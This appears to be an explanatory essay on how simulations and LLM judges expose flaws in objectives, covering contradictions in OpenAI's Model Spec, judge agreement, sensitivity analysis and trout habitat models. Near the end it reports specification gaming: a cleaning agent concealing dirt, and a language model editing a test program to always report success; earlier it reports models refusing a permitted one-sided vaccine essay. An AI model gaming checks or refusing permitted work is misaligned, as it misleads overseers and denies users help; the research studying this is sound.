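In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) searched the text of the August 2026 Model Spec directly for inconsistencies. They call two principles inconsistent if there is a possible situation where both apply and no answer can satisfy both, even given the document's exceptions and examples.

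One of their cases concerns code. Suppose a user pastes in this Python function and asks for explanatory comments, with nothing but code in the reply:

```
def area(w, h)
    return w * h
```

The function won't run because its first line is missing a colon at the end. Under one principle, a model that transforms a user's text should change only what the user asked it to change. Under another, code meant for use should typically run without syntax errors. Adding the colon breaks the first principle, and leaving it out breaks the second. Mentioning the error outside the code would ignore the request for code only, and the function still wouldn't run.

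OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's general method for settling conflicts. Every principle and instruction has a level of authority, and the higher level takes precedence. A safety rule therefore overrides a user's request for help making a bomb. But the two principles about code have the same level, so the ranking can't settle a conflict between them.

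A developer can find this fault using the document and the rules of Python, without evidence about users. She could argue that "typically" allows exceptions. The document would then have a gap rather than a contradiction, because it doesn't say whether this case is an exception.

That reply is harder to make about another of the cases. One principle requires models to obey applicable local law, and another requires them to tell users about anything they leave out for legal reasons. If a law requires an omission and forbids mentioning it, no answer can satisfy both principles. The principles conflict even if no country has such a law, though the conflict's practical importance depends on whether one does.

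Xie and colleagues extracted 405 principles, which make 81,810 possible pairs. They grouped related principles and had a language model search each group for contradictions. The model could report a pair only if it described a specific situation, explained why both principles applied and showed that nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. It reported 13 pairs, and two human reviewers confirmed five. Without these requirements, it reported 221 pairs, of which only three were real contradictions. Most apparent contradictions disappeared once the reviewers read the surrounding text.

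This is a reason to be cautious about the "thousands of cases of direct contradictions or interpretive ambiguities" that Zhang and colleagues reported in a summary of their study. A program could replace the missing colon with a missing bracket, or Python with another language, and generate a thousand requests from a single pair of clauses. The two counts are also hard to compare because Xie and colleagues examined a later version of the document, looked only for contradictions within one level of authority, and may have missed some of those.

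### A false belief that every model follows

Suppose a developer includes this principle: "When a student asks for help with homework, give a complete worked solution." The developer believes students learn most this way. But suppose most students copy the solution and would have learned more from a hint.

A program generates 1,000 homework requests, including algebra due tomorrow and an essay plan for a worried parent. Five models answer each request with a complete solution. Every answer scores 6 for thoroughness, so the standard deviation of the scores is zero. The judges compare the 5,000 answers with the written principles and pass them all.

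As with the clinic's printout, the results would have been the same if the authors had been right, so the models' agreement is no evidence about how students learn. It is decent evidence that the principle is clear and that training worked.

The scenarios might expose a conflict if the document also included a principle that models should help students become independent. Some models would then give hints while others gave solutions, and the developer would learn that her principles clash, but not which one to change. If she deleted the principle about independence, the models would stop disagreeing, but she wouldn't have corrected the false belief.

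Real specifications also contain premises about what is good for people. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a section to its specification in October 2025 that discourages language that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the model, presumably because it believes such reliance is bad for them. The belief is plausible, but testing it would require studies of real users, like Allcott and colleagues' Facebook trial.

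Models can also agree on an answer that violates their own written principles. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the judges found that this violated the Model Spec's instruction to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. A good explanation is that the document didn't make clear how a commitment to accuracy applies when a user openly asks for a one-sided essay. Zhang and colleagues suggest that public controversy has made it harder to treat vaccine safety as settled fact, but this is a weaker explanation because controversy doesn't change the medical evidence.

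### Whether the text or the model is at fault

Models may disagree for reasons unrelated to the text. The twelve models came from companies with different documents and training data. Even OpenAI's five differed in size and ability, and Xie and colleagues note that outsiders don't know which version of the Model Spec OpenAI used to train a given model. Zhang and colleagues accept that gaps in the text may be only one of several causes. Contentious subjects could also divide the models and make the judges stricter, which would produce some of the correlation even if every clause were clear.

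A developer could separate these causes by changing the text and keeping everything else the same. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed a specification, then gave them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if their specifications differed, which is good evidence that the text matters. To test a disputed clause, a developer could train several models on the old wording and several on a clearer one, then see whether disagreement falls. Reading the clauses is much cheaper, though, and the search by Xie and colleagues cost $55.62.

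### Judges with the same blind spots

The three judges in Zhang and colleagues' study agreed with one another about 72% of the time on average, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance. They flagged about 40% of answers as problematic, and judges who flagged that many at random would agree 52% of the time. The real judges agreed 20 percentage points more often than that, out of a possible 48, which gives a score of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

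In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 approved an answer that left both out, because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out established science was itself inaccurate. A developer can learn from this disagreement that the document needs to specify whether an omission counts as an error.

The result also depends on how the researchers count the judges' votes. All five models failed on 9.7% of the high-disagreement requests by majority vote, and on 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough to count as a failure.

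Agreement among judges can also mislead. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) warns that models from the same family share biases, so their agreement doesn't show that a rule is unambiguous. Zhang and colleagues used judges from three companies to check compliance, but relied on Claude to score the values.

OpenAI's own tests use a single model, GPT-5 Thinking, as the grader. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking also has the highest score of the six models compared, 89%, against 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. It may deserve that score, but a grader that misreads a clause is likely to approve answers based on the same misreading. To guard against such errors, people labelled sample answers and compared their verdicts with the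 grader's. These labels are an independent check on whether answers comply with the Model Spec, but not on whether its principles are good for users.

Using judges from several companies reduces this problem but may not remove it. The models may all have learned, from the same websites, that complete solutions are best for students. The judges could then share the developer's mistake even when she asks them about the principle itself.

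### Conflicts that nobody generated

The 3,307 values make almost 5.5 million pairs, and Zhang and colleagues sampled fewer than 3% of them. Because the values came from conversations with Claude, the list is skewed towards values that Claude tends to express. The models that wrote the requests also refused to write many dangerous ones, so too few requests covered real biological and chemical risks, where a contradiction could do the most harm.

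Guo and Wolfe's prompts have a different bias. Each one tests a particular clause, usually in a simple everyday situation, so a model could do well on all of them even if some clauses conflict in harder cases. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* about the examples OpenAI added to the spec in October 2026. He thinks many have obvious answers and don't show what a model should do when the choice is difficult.

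Developers can also test their rules on real conversations, as *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* recommends. This shows which conflicts come up in practice, but only among requests people have already made.

### How OpenAI revised its document

Among its usual reasons for updating the Model Spec, OpenAI lists ambiguities found in testing, where reasonable readings of the text lead to different behaviour. In September 2025 it ranked one of the top two levels of authority above the other, having previously ranked them equally. This settled every conflict between principles at the two levels.

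Other repairs were less complete. The August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false premises, but Xie and colleagues still found a contradiction about them in that version. If a developer wants a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" to feed straight into another program, one principle requires the model to point out the mistake and another requires it to translate without comment.

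On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, reducing harm, honesty, human agency and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new version has clearer guidance on trade-offs between goals and updated rules for conflicting instructions. Mowshowitz observes that the five values often conflict, so developers will need to test the new version too.

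It is unclear how much outside testing contributed to these changes. In its release notes, OpenAI credits public feedback for some earlier revisions but doesn't mention Zhang and colleagues' study. Xie and colleagues sent the five contradictions they found to the Model Spec's developers, who responded positively and began discussing them internally.

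## Which flaws in an objective a simulation exposes

Simulations expose some flaws in an objective more easily than others. A missing colon was enough to expose a conflict in OpenAI's Model Spec, while a thousand homework requests could not expose a false belief about how students learn. Many other flaws fall between these two. For example, when a boat burns and goes round in circles, anyone who knows what the designers wanted can see that something is wrong.

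The cases can be sorted by what a person needs, besides the simulation, to notice the flaw:

| What exposes the flaw | Flaw | Case |
|---|---|---|
| The run alone | Contradiction | Two rules in the Model Spec require opposite treatment of code with a missing colon |
| The run alone | No best plan | Without discounting, any saving share below 100% is worse than a slightly higher one, and 100% leaves nothing to consume |
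| The run alone | Self-defeat | All twenty households on a ring want an even mix, but at most four have it at once |
| The run alone | Strong dependence on one number | The estimated damage from a ton of carbon rises from $13 to $150 when only the discount rate changes |
| The run and an independent check | Unforeseen consequence | Schelling's residents ask for half and end up with about four-fifths |
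| The run and an independent check | Loophole | A racing boat scores more by circling than by finishing |
| The run and an independent check | Value premise with a visibly bad result | A tall man pays about $4,500 more tax than a short man with the same income |
| The run and an independent check | Behavioural premise that conflicts with data | Language-model agents play money games more selfishly than real people |
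| Neither | False premise with acceptable-looking results | Five models all give students complete solutions, on the false belief that students learn most that way |
| Neither | Harm left out | A simulated robot walks well, but the simulator doesn't track how hot its motors get |
| Neither | One measure as both goal and score | Simulated satisfaction with an advert follows from the simulated click |
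| Neither | Error shared with the judge | A model that misreads a rule grades answers based on the same misreading |

A flaw's place in the table depends on the simulator and on who reads the output. For example, long runs would have shown the robot's motors overheating if the simulator had tracked temperature.

### Flaws that need no outside evidence

*Analysis of Habitat-Selection Rules Using an Individual-Based Model* (Railsback and Harvey, 2002) uses a simulated trout stream to study what trout pursue when they choose where to feed. One rule in the literature has an animal minimise its risk of dying divided by its growth. Suppose a trout gains 0.1 grams a day in one spot and loses 0.1 grams in another, and its daily risk of dying is 0.004 in both. The ratios are 0.04 and −0.04, so the rule sends the trout to the spot where it loses weight. Doubling the risk there lowers the ratio to −0.08,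 which makes the rule favour that spot even more. Railsback and Harvey left this rule out of their tests because it gives nonsensical results when growth is negative, a flaw they could see without observing real fish.

In one simulation, trout maximised their chance of surviving the current day. This objective ignored starvation, because one day's food hardly affects whether a fish starves. Over 75 simulated days, only 17% of the youngest trout survived, compared with 38% of those that maximised growth. Many had starved while avoiding other dangers. Anyone who chose the objective to keep trout alive could therefore reject it, much as a company could reject a short-sighted recommender that loses watch time. But the simulation exposed this flaw only because it included starvation, which the objective left out.

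Strong dependence on one number is a weaker kind of flaw than the others in the first part of the table, because it shows only that an error in the number would matter, not that the number is wrong.

Language-model agents are harder to classify as part of a model or an experiment. The simulation can show the clinic's designers that the simulated widow's dizzy spells conflict with one of their premises, but not whether the spells or the premise is wrong. Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, argues that models can't confound economists because they can always trace a result back to what they built in. People in an experiment may behave in ways that no existing theory explains, if its rules leave them free to. The widow fits neither description, because her designers can't trace the dizzy spells to anything they wrote and she isn't a real patient. It seems best to treat what she does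 as a lead to follow up.

### When a bad result becomes recognisable

Simulation can expose bad values and can miss bad consequences. The height tax exposed a value premise that economists had used for decades, while the overheating of the motors, a physical problem, went undetected.

The clinic's objective counts every visit as one unit. This premise is easier to recognise as false when the designers give the program more freedom to act on it. It stays hidden if they forbid visits shorter than 20 minutes, but is obviously false if they allow one-minute visits.

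Designers can remove their sensible limits for one run to see what the objective recommends without them. In practice they are often tempted to add limits instead, like the clinic manager who sets a ten-minute minimum.

Optimizing an objective harder in simulation doesn't expose a harm that the simulator's output can't show. Suppose a misleading advert gets more simulated clicks than an honest one, and the simulator calculates its satisfaction score from clicks. More deceptive adverts would then score higher on both clicks and satisfaction. Someone would have to read the advert or talk to a buyer to discover the harm.

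An extreme result can also lead people to blame the wrong premise, as Duhem's point about testing many assumptions together suggests. Much of the recommendation to save 97.5% of output came from an assumption about the return on capital, although the result seemed to count against the Stern Review's ethics.

A good enough check would expose any flaw, but a simulation helps only if the check needs its output. The clinic's doctor needed the run to produce a timetable, which she could then reject using knowledge she already had. A trial with real students would expose the false belief about homework equally well if nobody had generated a single request, so further runs of the same kind would be a waste of money for finding that flaw.

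Designers can expose some hidden flaws by varying their premises, comparing the simulator with several facts about the world at once, or keeping a score that the objective doesn't use.

### Varying values together with facts

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) defines sensitivity analysis as the study of how much of the uncertainty in a model's output comes from each of its uncertain inputs. A value premise can be one of those inputs, so designers who disagree about how much weight to give future people can vary that weight just as they would vary a growth forecast.

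The simple economy from the debate over discounting shows how this works. Its objective recommends a growth rate of (*r* − *d*)/*e*, where *r* is the return on saving, *d* the pure time discount rate and *e* the aversion to inequality. If technical progress provides growth of *p* without any saving, saving has to provide the rest, so the best saving share is

*s* = ((*r* − *d*)/*e* − *p*) / *r*

Suppose an economist accepts a return of 4% but is unsure about the other three premises. She tries two values for each:

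| Value premises | No progress without saving | 1% progress without saving |
|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.1%, *e* = 1 | 97.5% | 72.5% |
| *d* = 0.1%, *e* = 2 | 48.8% | 23.8% |
| *d* = 2%, *e* = 1 | 50% | 25% |
| *d* = 2%, *e* = 2 | 25% | 0% |

Four of the eight combinations call for saving 25% of output or less. If she starts at the top left and changes one premise at a time, she misses all four and sees only 97.5%, 72.5%, 50% and 48.8%. She might then wrongly report that the objective calls for saving nearly half of output or more, whatever one assumes.

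She can also use the full table to work out how much of the disagreement comes from each source. The two value premises account for about 82% of the variance in the eight results, and technical progress accounts for the other 18%. Better growth forecasts would therefore resolve only a small part of the disagreement, so she should spend more of her time on the ethics. But these shares depend on the ranges she chose. If progress could be as high as 3%, it would account for 67% of the variance.

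Changing one premise at a time misses even more when there are more premises. Saltelli and colleagues picture all possible combinations as a cube with the usual settings at its centre. Changing one premise moves straight towards a face of the cube and never reaches a corner, so every point tried lies within a ball that just touches the faces. The ball fills about half the cube with three premises, but only a quarter of 1% with ten. They add that researchers who vary all the premises together nearly always find errors in their code too, because unusual combinations make faulty programs crash or malfunction.

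*What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) faults both the Stern Review and its opponents for lacking a rigorous sensitivity analysis and for taking highly uncertain numbers, such as discount rates, at face value.

The method's main limit is that people can vary only the premises they have thought of. All eight results above assume that each addition to capital raises output as much as the one before. An economist who had not thought to question this assumption, as Smith did, could not tell from her table how much it matters. Saltelli (2011) writes in *Sensitivity auditing* that a modeller does not learn how much whatever she holds fixed matters. Robustness audits of language-model agents have the same limit.

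Even a premise on the list can have the wrong range. To assess a proposed store for radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, modellers combined 286 smaller models. They let the rate at which water seeps through the rock vary between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Investigators then found that a form of chlorine from atmospheric nuclear tests had reached the depth of the proposed store, so water must have got there within decades. The revised rate was about three metres a year, 3,000 times the top of the range. According to Saltelli and colleagues, the modellers had treated the rock as uniform when it was full of cracks. Varying the rate within the original range could not have revealed this mistake.

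Designers can lengthen their list by asking other people to look for assumptions. A Dutch institute had calculated that overhead power lines might cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year. Researchers who later examined the calculation identified 35 assumptions, some of them unstated, and reviewed them in a workshop with experts from the institute. The most troublesome were embedded in figures borrowed from other disciplines, such as the estimates of relative risk, so the institute's modellers could have varied every step of their own calculation without changing those assumptions.

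This wider search is called *sensitivity auditing*. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) extends it to the motives, power relations and value judgements behind a model. This makes sense for a simulated objective, since the people who leave out a harm are often not the people who would suffer it. A patient might ask why the clinic's program ignores the bus journey. But a wider group can also overlook the same things, and nobody can tell from a long list of assumptions whether it is complete.

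### Matching several patterns at once

Many different user models can reproduce a single fact, such as average watch time. Volker Grimm and other ecologists addressed this kind of problem with pattern-oriented modelling, in which researchers reject a set of assumptions unless it reproduces several observed patterns at once.

Railsback and Harvey applied this approach to their simulated trout. They collected six patterns from studies of real fish and ran otherwise identical simulations with three objectives. The first was to maximise current growth, and the second was to maximise current survival. The third was to maximise "expected maturity", which is the chance of surviving the next 90 days, accounting for the risk of starvation, multiplied by how close the fish would then be to breeding size.

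| Pattern in real fish | Growth | Survival | Expected maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the largest fish leaves the best feeding spot, the next largest takes it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fish move to the edges of the stream in a flood | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Young fish use faster water when a larger species competes with them | Yes | No | Yes |
| Young fish use shallower water when predators are near | No | Yes | Yes |
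| Fish use faster water in warmer seasons | No | No | Yes |
| Fish accept more danger when food is scarce | No | No | Yes |

The flood alone would not have distinguished the three objectives, because all of them reproduce the trout's response to it. Fast water in midstream is both dangerous and a poor place to feed. Scarce food was a much better test. When Railsback and Harvey cut the food supply by two-thirds everywhere, the same spot still had the most food, so trout that maximised growth stayed where they were. Trout that looked 90 days ahead now risked starving, and most moved at once to a more dangerous place with more to eat.

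This is good evidence against the two simpler objectives as accounts of what trout pursue. It is weaker evidence for expected maturity, because an untested rule might also reproduce all six patterns. Deciding what counts as a match also takes judgement. In the studies of predators, real young trout moved to shallower, faster water, while the simulated ones moved to shallower water that flowed at about the same speed as before. Railsback and Harvey counted this as a success because most of the shallow water in one of the original experiments was also fast. That explanation is plausible, but they would need another experiment to confirm it.

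*Improving treatment outcomes in Ghana with agent-based model* applied the method to people as well. It compared simulated diabetes patients' rates of blood glucose control and medication use with data that included an 18-month study of 1,226 patients in Ghana. It also looked for realistic patterns in individual patients and in the processes that affect them, because a simulation could match one overall figure through errors that cancel out.

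A company could test its simulated viewers in the same way. It might require them to reproduce how long people watch, how often they come back and how many leave when the service suggests a break. A user model that fitted only watch time might then fail, which would expose a false premise about how people behave. The patterns have to be of different kinds, because two opposite accounts of why people watch can predict exactly the same watch times, as in the chocolate and kale example. More patterns in watch time would not distinguish the two accounts, but a survey that people answered honestly might.

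Even a perfect match would tell the company only what its viewers do, and not whether they are better off for doing it.

### Keeping a score that the objective does not use

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a simulated cleaner earns reward in a small world of squares with dirt on some of them. The researchers wrote two fixed strategies. One always takes dirt to the bin, and the other just conceals any dirt it is standing on. They ran both on 20 random layouts and recorded the reward alongside a separate score for the intended result:

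| Strategy | Reward | Separate score |
|---|---|---|
| Conceal the dirt | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Take it to the bin | 23.9 | 3.6 |

A designer who saw only the rewards would have thought the strategies equally good or slightly preferred concealment. The separate score exposed the loophole without anyone having to watch the cleaner, and before any agent had learned to use it.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) does the same with an arithmetic puzzle that a language model solves by writing code. The model gets its reward if a test program reports success, but it can also edit the program to always report success. The researchers separately check whether the model solved the puzzle, and count a run as cheating if the test reports success but the answer is wrong. They chose arithmetic because a computer can check it exactly and with little computation.

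Few objectives for people have such a convenient second score. Suppose the clinic's designers add patients' recovery to their simulator. If they assume that every visit helps recovery equally, the new score will favour short visits just as the old one did. The new score can correct the mistake only if they use estimates of the benefits from a study of real patients.

Two scores can share an error even when different judges produce them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes language models that earn reward when another language model, the judge, decides that their answers meet a list of criteria. To test whether the answers had really improved, the researchers had a panel of three stronger models from different companies mark them again, and gave credit for a criterion only if all three judged it met. The panel's agreement with human graders was within the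 range of agreement among human graders, so it is a good check on the judge. But the judge and the panel use the same list, so if a list for medical advice failed to require a warning about chest pain, an answer without the warning could get full marks from both.

Once designers add a separate score to the objective, it also stops being an independent check on that objective. When robot designers penalised predicted motor heat, the new objective favoured controllers that kept the prediction low, whether or not the motors stayed cool. The designers could trust the new controller because they also tested it on a real robot.
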